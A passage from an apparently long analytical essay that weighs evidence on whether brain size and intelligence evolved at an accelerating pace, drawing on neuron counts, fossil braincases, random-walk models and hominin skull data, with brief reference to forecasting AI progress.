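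Birds' tightly packed neurons seem to explain much of this. To count neurons, researchers grind brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope, and identify the neurons with a stain that marks only their nuclei. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) used this method and found that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the forebrain, where their counts equal or exceed those of some primates with much larger brains.

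Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, extended the counts to 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. They suggest that active flight requires many neurons in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, but prevents birds from growing much larger brains. On average, a bird or mammal has about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass, though its brain is only six to eight times as large. A goldcrest, a songbird weighing 4.5 grams, has 164 million neurons, about twice as many as the 83 million in a 90 kg Nile crocodile.

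These counts also help explain why relative brain size is a better guide in some groups than in others. Bird species with relatively large brains tend to have more neurons per gram of brain than expected for its size, so relative brain size in birds is an indirect measure of neuron numbers. Kverková and colleagues found the same pattern in primates but not in mammals as a whole.

Neuron counts are still a noisy predictor of intelligence. In *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) calculate that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers across mammals and 60% across birds. Presumably many of a larger animal's extra neurons serve its larger body. Within species the evidence is mixed. Guppies with more neurons performed better in a population bred for brain size, but laboratory mice with more neurons did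 not. Some of the counts are also uncertain. Caspar and colleagues had earlier argued that whales have more cortical neurons than people but are not more intelligent. They withdrew the argument after work on a minke whale suggested that previous estimates for whales were much too high.

### The dispute over *Tyrannosaurus rex*

In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated the number of neurons in dinosaur brains from the size of the braincase, because neurons can't be counted in fossils. She argued that large predators such as *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes. If she is right, something like a monkey's intelligence existed before 66 million years ago and then disappeared, and part of the later rise in mammals only returned intelligence to a level that animals had already reached.

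The estimate depends on how much of the braincase the brain filled and how many neurons each gram of brain tissue contained. In many reptiles the brain fills only part of the braincase, and assuming a bird-like neuron density gives far more neurons than assuming a reptile-like one. Caspar and colleagues challenged the estimate in 2024, arguing that the braincases of most dinosaurs, including *T. rex*, look more like those of living reptiles than those of birds.

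Jensen and colleagues replied in 2025 that this neglected warm-bloodedness. A warm-blooded animal uses energy quickly and has to find a lot of food, which might favor a larger brain with more neurons. Caspar and colleagues answered with a survey of nine extinct groups that show evidence of warm blood, leaving out the closest relatives of birds and mammals. Seven of the nine show no marked brain enlargement, so warm blood does not seem to have been enough to produce large brains. The two teams agree that estimates of neuron numbers in these dinosaurs are too vague to support any conclusion about their intelligence.

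Estimates for extinct species are also vague because the range of plausible values widens with the length of the evolutionary branch between the target and the measured species. Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, tested ways to predict the traits of unmeasured species, with dinosaur neuron numbers as one example. *T. rex* lived roughly 100 million years after its lineage split from that of birds, so its estimated neuron count is weak evidence for dating monkey-like intelligence to the Cretaceous.

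### Four jumps in 300 million years

Counts from living animals can still show roughly where on the family tree neuron numbers changed. Kverková and colleagues used a statistical model to find branches where the relation between neuron number and brain or body mass shifted. They found only four major increases in over 300 million years. These occurred in the ancestors of mammals, of birds, of the "core land birds" (which include hawks, owls, parrots and songbirds) and of monkeys and apes. They found none among reptiles other than birds, and snakes lost cerebellar neurons relative to their body mass.

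So few changes in so long a time look like steps, which counts against smooth acceleration. But the model only assigns each shift to a whole branch of the evolutionary tree. The branch leading to mammals starts at their split from the reptile line, more than 300 million years ago, and lasts over 100 million years. A sudden jump or a slow climb along it could have produced the same neuron counts in living animals. Kverková and colleagues also reported shifts only in groups with more than three sampled species, so they could have missed recent changes in small groups. They had too little data to include fish and amphibians.

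Fossil braincases show some of the changes along those branches, and these look more gradual. Caspar and colleagues report that the brains of mammal ancestors were noticeably larger by about 245 million years ago and grew further in the Late Triassic. On the bird side, the dinosaurs called coelurosaurs evolved larger brains bit by bit across the Jurassic and Cretaceous.

Many of their relatives show no such trend. The ceratosaurs, another group of mostly predatory dinosaurs, still had small brains of an ancient shape after about 150 million years. Some early increases in relative brain size also did not continue. *Children of time* (Mussini, 2023) describes *Kawingasaurus*, a small burrowing relative of mammals' ancestors that lived about 255 million years ago and independently evolved a structure like the neocortex. Its EQ of 0.52 was three times that of other early relatives of mammals,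 but well below the average for mammals today.

### Mammals grew bodies before brains

According to Mussini's summary of a 2022 study by Ornella Bertrand and colleagues, body mass rose quickly in many mammal lineages right after the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Widespread growth of brains relative to bodies, and of the neocortex in particular, began only about 10 million years later. EQ would have fallen while bodies were outgrowing brains, so a paleontologist with only the first few million years of this record would have seen a decline.

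Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, studied 107 extinct and 1,311 living species. When brain mass is plotted against body mass on logarithmic axes, the species in a group fall near a straight line, and the researchers looked for points in the family tree where a lineage moved to a new line. They found 30 distinct lines and therefore 29 moves, 16 of which involved a change in slope. Most of the early slope changes came in a burst close to the mass extinction 66 million years ago, and after a long gap another burst came around 23 million years ago.

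EQ is hard to compare between groups because the slope relating brain size to body size differs among them. The slope was 0.51 in the earliest mammals and is 0.23 in great apes. If a great ape lineage grew ten times heavier and followed the great ape slope, its brain would become 1.7 times as large. The expected factor under Jerison's formula is 4.6, so the lineage's EQ would fall by almost two-thirds. An early mammal lineage that grew tenfold along its own group's slope would lose only 30% of its EQ. Neither drop would be a departure from the group's normal pattern.

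Chris Venditti, Joanna Baker and Robert Barton proposed a simpler explanation in 2024. They argue that the relation between brain and body mass is curved even on logarithmic axes, flattening among large species. Straight lines fitted to different groups would then have different slopes partly because some groups contain larger animals. If Venditti and colleagues are right, some of the 16 slope changes that Smaers and colleagues counted in mammals were not evolutionary events.

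Smaers and colleagues find that average brain size fell disproportionately compared with body size in bats, marsupials, shrews and their relatives, and many rodents. Bats and rodents together make up more than half of living mammal species.

### Whales and elephants

Whales show the clearest stepwise increases in encephalization quotient (EQ), a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mussini gives an estimated EQ of 0.465 for the last common ancestor of whales and hippos. The first fully aquatic whales, which lived between about 53 and 30 million years ago, had a similar EQ. Around 35 million years ago, when the group that includes all living whales appeared, EQ reached about 1.4. A second increase began 15 to 20 million years ago among the ancestors of dolphins and their close relatives, and living dolphins have EQs of 4 to 5. EQ therefore changed little for a long period, then roughly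 tripled twice in the lineage leading to dolphins.

It is less clear how much the brains themselves grew. In Smaers and colleagues' reconstruction, early toothed whales had smaller brains than their ancestors, but their bodies had shrunk even more. So part of the first rise in EQ may have happened while brains were shrinking, though the authors warn that this depends on how one interprets the fossils. The second rise is better evidence of growing intelligence, because dolphins' brains grew while their bodies shrank.

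Dolphins are also the best candidate for a recent speed-up outside the human lineage. Mussini notes that in some lineages of dolphins and their relatives, relative brain size rose faster over the last 10 million years than it did in hominins. This supports the idea that hominins were not unique. But a single step increase would also produce a fast period after a slow one, so evidence of sustained acceleration would have to include several successively faster periods.

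The elephant record looks more gradual. *Moeritherium*, an early relative from about 35 million years ago, had an EQ of around 0.2. Brains and bodies grew in proportion until about 30 million years ago, when relative brain size began a sustained rise in small steps. By about 8 million years ago, the common ancestor of elephants and mammoths probably had an EQ similar to a living elephant's, which is roughly ten times that of *Moeritherium*.

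After a tenfold rise over 22 million years, the EQ of elephants stayed about the same, and in some extinct branches of the family it fell. The earlier rise equals a doubling every 6.6 million years. At that rate, EQ would have more than doubled again by now, and with acceleration it would have risen further.

The one striking exception is *Palaeoloxodon falconeri*, a dwarf elephant that lived on Sicily about half a million years ago and had an EQ of around 4, similar to a dolphin's. It descended from full-sized elephants, so much of the increase in EQ must come from its body shrinking. Mussini adds that its brain may have been near the minimum size at which an elephant's brain can work. He also thinks the species may have been unusually intelligent, since it matured slowly and lived long for an elephant. Its intelligence is hard to judge from skeletons alone.

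### Monkeys and apes

The earliest relatives of primates, from about 66 million years ago, nearly all had smaller brains for their size than any living lemur or tarsier. The monkeys of the Americas separated from those of Africa and Asia more than 36 million years ago. Fossils suggest that both lines began with an EQ of about 1, using a version of EQ that accounts for how closely species are related. Both lines later passed 3 independently.

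In the Americas, spider monkeys and capuchins reached that level separately, some time after 27 million years ago. In Africa and Asia, monkeys and apes each evolved larger, more folded brains within the last 18 million years. Mussini concludes from fossils and behavioral studies that high general intelligence almost certainly evolved at least three times in Africa and Asia, in baboons, macaques and apes. Smaers and colleagues find a similar delay. Early monkeys and apes kept the scaling of the first mammals until shortly after 23 million years ago, and then it changed in several branches in quick succession.

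Neuron counts suggest the change came earlier, on the branch leading to the common ancestor of all monkeys and apes. Both dates could be right if neurons became denser first and brains grew later. In that case, fossil braincases record only the growth in size, and the rise in primate intelligence started earlier and was more spread out than they suggest.

### Birds and octopuses

*Archaeopteryx*, which lived about 150 million years ago, had a brain no larger for its body than those of some other dinosaurs. Mussini relies mainly on a 2020 study by Daniel Ksepka and colleagues for the later history of bird brains. Ostriches, fowl and pigeons kept brains in the same range relative to body size. Soon after the mass extinction 66 million years ago, the ancestors of most other living birds evolved larger brains and smaller bodies, and several of their descendants later evolved much larger brains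 independently.

Among birds, crows and parrots evolved the largest brains relative to their body size. Parrots did this by becoming smaller, while crows grew larger and their brains grew even faster than their bodies. Both ended up with EQs similar to those of apes.

The timing of that last stage is mostly guesswork. The oldest crow fossils are about 15 million years old and are mainly fragments of limb bones. For parrots, Mussini infers from living species that their common ancestor 30 to 40 million years ago was probably intelligent. The kea of New Zealand, which belongs to an early branch of the family, is good at solving puzzles, and so are many other parrots. This inference is sensible, but it can't show whether the ancestor's brain had grown suddenly or over 20 million years.

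Octopuses have no bony braincase, so the evidence about their brains is even more indirect. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived nearly 600 million years ago and probably had no brain. Mussini argues convincingly that octopus intelligence is not that ancient, though some writers have treated it as if it were. The nautilus, which still has a shell like those of early cephalopods, has a simple ring-shaped brain. The ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish reduced or lost their shells within the last 360 million years, and living octopuses share an ancestor from the late Mesozoic. The vampire squid, an early branch of the octopus lineage, has a smooth brain, while several kinds of coastal octopus have folded lobes, so the folds probably evolved later and more than once. This evidence places octopus-level intelligence late in the history of animals, but the dates are uncertain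 by tens of millions of years.

### The last 100 million years

| Lineage | Main increases (million years ago) | Appearance of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestors of mammals | From about 245 | Gradual |
| Coelurosaurs, including early birds | Jurassic and Cretaceous | Gradual |
| Most living birds | Soon after 66 | Step |
| Whales | About 35, then from 15–20 | Steps |
| Elephants | 30 to 8 | Gradual, then flat |
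| Monkeys and apes | Mostly after 27 | Burst in several branches |
| Parrots | Before 30–40 | Too sparse to tell |
| Crows | Probably after 15 | Too sparse to tell |
| Octopuses | Probably after 100 | Too sparse to tell |

Mussini assembled most of these dates to estimate how often technological civilizations might arise on other planets. He looked for general intelligence, social life, tool use and socially learned behavior, the traits that human culture built on. He finds that most of these traits appeared within roughly the last 100 million years, less than a fifth of the time since animals became common as fossils.

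Mussini's method somewhat favors recent dates. Tool use and social learning rarely leave fossils, so he traces them back from living species and would miss an extinct group that used tools but left no descendants. He replies that such animals should at least have left skulls with large braincases, and that nobody has found any. Even troodontids, which had the largest brains for their size of any non-bird dinosaurs, had EQs like those of ostriches and chickens.

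That is a good answer for abilities that need a large brain, but some abilities may not need one. Caspar and colleagues point to small-brained fish that match primates on some cognitive tests, and *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* discusses fish that use tools. Mussini also started from animals already famous for their intelligence, so his list was unlikely to include lineages whose brains stayed the same size or shrank. The bats, marsupials and rodents show that there were many such lineages.

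Even if the dates are right, a cluster of recent dates doesn't show that the evolution of intelligence accelerated. If the largest brains had always grown at Hanson's steady rate, doubling every 34 million years, the largest brain 100 million years ago would have been about an eighth the size of today's largest. An ability that required a brain a quarter of today's maximum size could not have appeared until 68 million years ago, but several lineages might then have evolved it within a fairly short time. This would look much like Mussini's cluster, even though the doubling time had never changed. Mussini's own explanation doesn't require a growing pressure toward intelligence either. He argues that the variety of animals grew exponentially and the range of their intelligence widened with it. He doubts that a cooling climate set off the change, because elephants, primates and parrots all evolved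 large brains in warm regions.

Premise 1 requires increases to become larger or more frequent within that window, and the table shows little sign of this. Most of the dated increases began more than 15 million years ago. Over the last 10 million years, relative brain size rose quickly in some dolphins but hardly changed in elephants.

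## Does the rise in maximum brain size need a driving force?

The largest animal brains are far larger than they were 500 million years ago, yet many bats, rodents and marsupials evolved smaller brains relative to their bodies. Both can happen without any general pressure toward intelligence. If brain size changes at random in many lineages and can't fall below some minimum, the largest brains will tend to get larger because sizes can spread further up than down.

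The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould popularized this idea in his 1996 book *Full House*. He imagined a drunk staggering along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. The drunk is as likely to step toward one as the other, but he can't pass the wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter. Gould thought the complexity of life had risen in much the same way, starting from bacteria near the lower limit.

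The paleobiologist Daniel McShea distinguished two kinds of trend in 1994. In a passive trend, the average or maximum rises because lineages spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, most lineages tend toward larger values. "Passive" describes only the overall pattern, so natural selection may still have caused every individual change.

Horses are an example of how a passive trend can be mistaken for a driven one. The paleontologist Bruce MacFadden found that they stayed between about 10 and 50 kg for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history, after which some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Textbooks used to show them growing steadily larger the whole time. Gould pointed out that if a dwarf horse had been the only survivor, hardly anyone would have noticed a trend toward larger size.

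### Testing for a drive

One of McShea's tests is whether the minimum rises along with the maximum. In the simulations in *Evolutionary Trends*, when lineages spread at random, some remain near the lower limit, but a general tendency to increase raises the minimum too.

Across vertebrates, this test suggests a passive trend, since lampreys still have very small brains. Within primates, the minimum brain size has risen since their earliest relatives. This suggests a driving force but doesn't prove one, because the small-brained species could have died out for reasons unrelated to brain size.

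A more direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often the trait increased. The ancestor must be well above the minimum, as *Evolutionary Trends* explains, because the descendants of an animal near the minimum will probably have larger values even without a driving force. The results for brains vary by group. EQ rose in several branches of monkeys and apes, but leveled off in elephants and fell in some of their extinct relatives.

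In 2010, Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar compared the growth of relative brain size across groups of mammals. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* summarizes their finding that the cat family shows little increase over its entire history, while the dog family and the monkeys and apes show an accelerating change. This is some of the best support for premise 1 outside hominins. It is also evidence against a general law, because such a law should apply to cats as well.

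Shultz and Dunbar linked the difference to social life, because relative brain size rose faster in groups where more of the living genera form lasting bonds. The link is in doubt, because *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* reports the opposite tendency in African mole-rats and cites several other studies that found no connection between sociality and relative brain size in mammals.

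These results can still fit a passive trend overall. *Evolutionary Trends* notes that a trend can be passive across a large group and driven within its parts, as long as the parts move in different directions. Brain size seems to follow this pattern.

### A random-walk model

A simple model shows how fast the maximum can rise without a driving force. The model uses the logarithm of brain size, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes. Every million years, each lineage takes a random step up or down, of typical size σ. The steps partly cancel, so after t million years a typical lineage has moved about σ√t from where it started.

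The largest of many lineages will have moved further. Among N independent draws from a bell curve, the highest lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, so:

rise in maximum log brain size ≈ σ√(2t ln N)

If N is fixed, the maximum rises with the square root of time. Twice the increase takes four times as long, so growth keeps slowing.

Now suppose the lineages multiply at a net rate r (new lineages minus extinctions). Then N = e^(rt) and ln N = rt, which gives:

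rise in maximum log brain size ≈ σ√(2t × rt) = σ√(2r) × t

The logarithm now rises at a constant speed, σ√(2r). The largest brain therefore grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time of 0.69 ÷ σ√(2r).

The table uses illustrative values of σ = 0.07 and r = 0.02. It lists brain sizes as multiples of the starting size. With r = 0.02, one lineage becomes about 22,000 in 500 million years.

| Million years | Largest brain, 22,000 lineages throughout | Largest brain, 1 lineage multiplying to 22,000 |
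|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 23 | 4 |
| 200 | 84 | 16 |
| 300 | 230 | 67 |
| 400 | 520 | 270 |
| 500 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

If the number of lineages is fixed, maximum brain size grows 23-fold in the first 100 million years but only about twofold in the last 100 million. If lineages multiply, it doubles about every 50 million years. In both cases, a typical lineage's brain ends up only about five times larger or smaller than it began.

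The doubling time keeps shrinking only if something keeps increasing the speed. Doubling the step size would halve the doubling time, as would quadrupling the branching rate. A constant upward bias, or driving force, would add a constant amount to the speed, making the doubling time shorter but still fixed. Growth can therefore be exponential without a driving force, and a constant one wouldn't make it faster than exponential.

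### Russell's curve and Mussini's explanation

In 1983 the paleontologist Dale Russell published a curve of this exponential kind. He plotted the highest known EQ at various dates over the last half-billion years and fitted the line:

ln EQ = 0.0135 × (531 − age in millions of years) − 6.23

At a growth rate of 0.0135 per million years, the highest EQ doubled about every 51 million years. Hanson's figure of 34 million years is for absolute brain size, so the two needn't match.

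The fit is rough at both ends. Russell used living lancelets, lampreys and coelacanths as stand-ins for extinct Paleozoic animals. The line gives an EQ of about 2.6 for the present day, far below the human value of around 7. The sharp upturn in the Cenozoic points looks like acceleration, but at least three of those points represent members of our own genus, *Homo*.

Bogonovich (2011), in *Intelligence's likelihood and evolutionary time frame*, presented a way to test whether random spreading could explain the growth of intelligence. According to Mussini, such models suggest that spreading alone may be too slow to produce Russell's curve and that some compounding factor may be needed. The fixed-N formula has the same problem because its growth keeps slowing.

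Mussini proposes that the compounding factor is the growing diversity of life. Each lineage is another chance for unusual intelligence to evolve, so if the number of lineages grows exponentially, so does the number of chances. This is the multiplying version of the model, in which the cluster of intelligent animals in the last 100 million years needs no special trigger.

The number of intelligent lineages can grow much faster than the maximum brain size. With the values in the table, about one lineage reaches the 1,100-fold mark after 500 million years. Roughly 7 would be past it 50 million years later, and about 40 after another 50 million. Over those 100 million years, the total number of lineages would grow only about sevenfold, and the doubling time of the largest brain would not change. So Mussini could be right that intelligence is rapidly becoming more common, even if the growth in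 maximum brain size is not accelerating.

The rise in elephants' EQ, about tenfold in 22 million years, is harder to explain this way. The same σ would give a typical change of about 1.4-fold over that time, so a tenfold rise would be a seven-standard-deviation event, too rare to expect even among thousands of lineages. Either EQ changes in much larger steps in some lineages than in others, or selection favored higher EQ in elephants for a long time. Random spreading may explain the overall shape of the curve, but probably not every steep rise within it.

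### Has diversity grown exponentially?

Mussini's explanation works only if lineages multiplied at a steady rate, and paleontologists disagree about whether they did. In *How Did Life Become So Diverse?*, Benton and Emerson (2007) report that the number of land vertebrate families in the fossil record rises exponentially, while the number of insect families rises almost linearly. Marine invertebrates and land plants seem to diversify in steps.

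The steps could mean that diversity repeatedly reached a limit. The paleontologist Jack Sepkoski treated the oceans like an island that can support only so many species, which gives an S-shaped curve or a series of them. Benton and Emerson doubt that any such global limit exists, partly because new species create opportunities for others. They think life as a whole is more likely to follow a "damped exponential", in which growth gradually slows.

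Some of the increase may also be an illusion, because old rocks preserve fewer fossils. Benton and Emerson argue that this matters much less for counts of families than for counts of species. Work by Roger Close and colleagues in 2020 supports the view that uneven geographic sampling produced the exponential pattern. But in 2022 Pedro Cermeño and colleagues simulated regional diversity and found mostly exponential growth, interrupted by mass extinctions and by the destruction of species-rich regions as continents moved.

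How diversity grew makes little difference to the acceleration argument, because none of the possible patterns shortens the doubling time of maximum brain size. The doubling time stays fixed if diversity grew exponentially and gets longer if diversity leveled off, grew in a straight line or followed a damped exponential.

Only a branching rate that rises with diversity would do so. Benton and Emerson suggest that more species may lead to more speciation, and Mussini makes a similar point. But none of them claims that diversity has grown faster than exponentially, and the square root in the formula weakens the effect of any increase in branching. Shang (2025), in *Accelerations of the Phanerozoic biogeosystems*, found that the rate of change in the number of marine animal genera both rose and fell over time.

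### Lineweaver's objection

The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver doubts that there is a general trend to explain. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), he argues against what he calls the "Planet of the Apes Hypothesis", the belief that animals tend to get smarter and that other species would evolve human-like intelligence if humans no longer filled that role.

His main complaint is that people chose to study EQ because humans have the highest. He draws a mock chart of the "nasalization quotient", the ratio of nose length to body length, which rises over 200 million years toward the elephant. Any extreme trait will show a rise if you trace it through the ancestors of the animal that has it. He also notes that on the standard EQ chart, most lineages stay roughly flat after they split from ours, and a single line can represent one species or thousands.

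Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved independently on separate continents, and it hasn't. *On the unlikelihood of intelligent life*, a forum post, quotes a fuller version of the argument, in which New Zealand, Madagascar, India and South America were separate evolutionary experiments that lasted 10 to 100 million years and produced nothing more human-like than they started with. Harry Jerison had also found little increase in relative brain size among the native land mammals of South America and Australia while those continents were isolated.

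The claim that nothing changed is too strong, since capuchins in South America use tools and kea in New Zealand solve puzzles. Mussini cites both as evidence that the preconditions for human culture evolved repeatedly. He adds that modern humans evolved from an ape-like starting point in less than 10 million years, so other clever animals may need more time. This second argument is less convincing, because dolphins have had large brains for at least 15 million years and have not developed anything like human technology.

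Lineweaver argues that the repeated cases weren't independent. Dolphins and humans inherited a head, a brain and hundreds of millions of years of shared genetic machinery from a common ancestor, so similar outcomes may reflect the limited changes available to both. Mussini answers with the octopus, whose brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates. The octopus shows that large, complex brains don't require a shared ancestral brain, though a single case can't establish how likely intelligence is.

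The isolated landmasses are evidence against a universal drive, which should have worked there too. They are much weaker evidence against a passive trend, because the largest brain would grow less where there were fewer lineages. With σ at 0.07, it would grow about fourfold in 50 million years among 50 lineages and nearly eightfold among 5,000, and the average would not rise in either case.

### The bias from studying survivors

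Researchers usually measure evolutionary rates in groups that survived and became large, and these groups are not typical. *Evolutionary Tempo, Supertaxa, and Living Fossils* (Budd and Mann, 2025) models this by giving each species a "tempo" that speeds up or slows down its speciation, extinction and genetic change together. The tempo drifts over time and tends to return to an average value.

After 500 million years in the model, the average surviving group has about 60,000 species, but a randomly chosen species belongs to a group of about 400,000. Most groups are small, and a few very large ones contain most of the species. These large groups typically evolved fast when they were young and then slowed down. The direct ancestors of a typical living species also evolved at nearly twice the normal tempo until about 100 million years ago, and the expected tempo then falls toward the present.

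This bias can't explain an apparent acceleration, because it makes early evolution look faster than recent evolution, and it could even hide a real acceleration. But it does inflate estimates of how fast evolution usually goes, so a forecaster who took r or σ from successful groups would overestimate how fast other groups evolve.

If a lineage is chosen for its large brain, counting the increases and decreases in brain size along it can suggest a drive that never existed. In the random-walk model with multiplying lineages, brain size grows at a fairly steady percentage rate along the line leading to the largest-brained species, even though every step was equally likely to go up or down. A steady rise along the human line is therefore weak evidence of a drive, though a rise whose rate kept increasing would be harder to explain this way.

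### What a forecaster could extrapolate

According to McShea, if a drive acts on most primates, we can expect further increases in intelligence in any given species, including ours. But if the trend is passive, he wrote, most species away from the lower limit are "just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it". A forecaster could then extrapolate the maximum across all lineages, for as long as lineages keep multiplying, but not the future of any one lineage. The extrapolated maximum would have a constant doubling time of tens of millions of years.

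A passive trend also gives premise 2 little support, because it involves no force pushing toward intelligence that technology could inherit. The effect of numbers might carry over, since a larger number of varied attempts produces a better best result. But AI developers keep what works and aim for more capable models, which is a strong upward bias rather than random variation. The steady pace of the random-walk model is therefore no reason to expect steady AI progress either.

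## Did human ancestors' brains grow steadily, in bursts or ever faster?

Hominin skulls provide the best-measured test of premise 1. Hominin braincases more than tripled in volume in about three million years, and researchers have argued for half a century about whether they grew steadily, in bursts or ever faster. The random-walk model can produce growth at a steady percentage rate, so the question is whether that rate kept rising.

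The averages below come from Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Some rest on very few skulls.

| Species | Age (million years) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.5 | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (East Africa) | 1.6–1.5 | 825 | 4 |
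| *Homo erectus* (Java, China) | 1.3–0.1 | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.6–0.2 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 0.18–0.04 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | 0.05–0.01 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 0 | 1,330 | Over 500 |

From *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, average brain size grew by a factor of 1.85 in roughly 1.9 million years. From *Homo ergaster* to the people of the late Ice Age, it grew by a factor of 1.82 in roughly 1.5 million years. The second pace is slightly faster, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of so few skulls. In the 3.5 million years before *Australopithecus afarensis*, the average seems to have grown by only about a fifth. Growth therefore appears to speed up on a graph that begins seven million years ago, but hardly at all if the graph begins 3.5 million years ago.

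### One long rise or two bursts?

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier datasets into a series of 233 skulls covering the last 3.2 million years. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of their volumes rises by 0.416 per million years. On this line, volume grows by 52% per million years and doubles every 1.7 million years (0.693 ÷ 0.416).

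The line gives a brain volume of about 405 ml three million years ago, 615 ml two million years ago, 930 ml one million years ago and 1,410 ml at present. This growth is exponential, so it doesn't support a forecast of shrinking doubling times.

Gingerich does not think the growth was steady, though. He sorted the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, which is about as precisely as anyone can date them, and lightly smoothed the averages. Then he compared each stretch of five or more bins with a random walk. A stretch counts as stasis if it changed less than a random walk would, and as directional if it changed more. He found four phases:

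- stasis from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago
- growth from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago
- stasis from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago
- growth from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago

The boundaries between growth and stasis are blurry. Some periods counted as growth begin 1.1 million years ago, while some counted as stasis last until 400,000 years ago.

Two bursts could still be a kind of acceleration if the second was faster, but a rough check using averages from Tattersall and colleagues doesn't show that. If the first burst took brains from the 461 ml of *Australopithecus africanus* to the 825 ml of *Homo ergaster*, they grew by 79% in half a million years. Two African skulls from the second period of stasis, about a million years old, each held 995 ml. Growth from there to 1,499 ml is 51% in about 700,000 years, which is slower. Starting the first burst from *Homo habilis* instead makes the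 two about equally fast. I would not put much weight on either comparison.

A different dataset shows a similar pattern. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, fitted a line with movable breaks to data from skulls going back almost ten million years. The slope was 0.03 until 2.1 million years ago, 0.35 from then until 1.3 million years ago, and 0.14 afterwards. The last slope has a margin of error of 0.13 and averages over a period of stasis and a burst, so it can't establish that growth slowed. But such a low slope would be surprising if growth had kept accelerating.

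Du, Zipkin and colleagues concluded in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (2018) that brain size increased gradually. They used 94 fossils from 13 species, dating from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago, according to the University of Stirling's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over three million years* (2018). They compared six models: a random walk, gradual growth, stasis, and three in which stasis gave way to a random walk, to gradual growth or to stasis at a new level. Gradual growth fitted best by a wide margin.

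"Gradual" growth here can be very uneven. In the model, each step is random but upward on average, so brains can shrink for a while. None of the six models has a growth rate that keeps rising, so the result is little evidence for or against acceleration. The data also stop before most of Gingerich's second burst, and they include *Paranthropus*, a side branch that Gingerich leaves out.

Much of the disagreement comes from the width of the time bins. Gingerich repeated his analysis with several widths, using the same skulls each time:

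| Width of bins | Pattern |
|---|---|
| No bins | Mostly stasis |
| 50,000 years | Stasis, random change, stasis, random change |
| 100,000 years | Stasis, growth, stasis, growth |
| 200,000 years | Random change, growth, random change, growth |
| One line through everything | Growth |

Wide bins average out the ups and downs, which makes any net change look more directional. Du and colleagues used bins of 200,000 years, toward the wide end of the scale, where growth looks steadiest, though they report that other widths gave the same answer. The breaks near 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appear at most of Gingerich's bin widths, which is some reason to take the two bursts seriously. It is much less certain whether the quiet periods between them were true stasis.

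### Did brains grow within species?

The average brain size of a group can rise in three ways: existing species evolve larger brains, new large-brained species appear, or small-brained species die out. Du and colleagues divided the hominin increase among these. The evolution of larger brains within existing species accounted for 88% of it when they classified the fossils into few species and 64% when they classified them into more.

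Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls. They built 1,000 versions of the dataset and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees to allow for uncertainty about dates, body sizes, species and family relationships. They split each skull's age into two numbers, the average age of its species and how much older or younger the skull was than that average, so they could test separately whether later species had larger brains and whether later members of the same species did.

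Later members of a species had larger brains for their body size. Once the model accounted for body mass, neither a species' average age nor the number of times its lineage had split made a significant difference to brain size. Püschel and colleagues conclude that brains grew within species, and that the gains carried over to new species because those species tended to have larger bodies. The result held when they merged disputed species, dropped those with only one skull, or changed how they estimated body mass.

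Tattersall and colleagues interpret the same record almost the opposite way, arguing that most increases in brain size coincided with the arrival of new species, with few clear trends within any of them. Their best example of stasis is *Homo ergaster* in East Africa, where skulls between about 2 million and 900,000 years old show no consistent increase. They suspect that these skulls belong to several species, but separating them by species would not produce a trend.

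The same skulls from Java can show brain growth within one species or a jump between species, depending on how they are classified. The oldest group, from Sangiran, has an average brain volume of 917 ml and is 1.3 to 1.0 million years old. Skulls from Sambungmacan average 986 ml and are probably about 500,000 years old, and those from Ngandong average 1,148 ml and are about 110,000 years old. If all of them are *Homo erectus*, brain volume increased by 25% within one species. If the Ngandong people were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, most of that increase occurred between species.

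A similar problem affects Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. Püschel and colleagues assigned disputed skulls to one species or the other at random in each dataset. This is a sensible way to treat individual skulls, but it can't settle whether the species are real units.

Growth within species would be evidence of a driven trend, because it means that ordinary populations kept changing in the same direction. Tattersall and colleagues also give some support to a drive, since they see brains growing independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia. But the drive need not have been constant. Du and colleagues calculated how much brains should grow in 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations, under steady natural selection of typical strength. They took a selection strength of 0.28 from studies of many traits and estimated from modern humans that brain size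 can respond by 0.006% per unit of selection:

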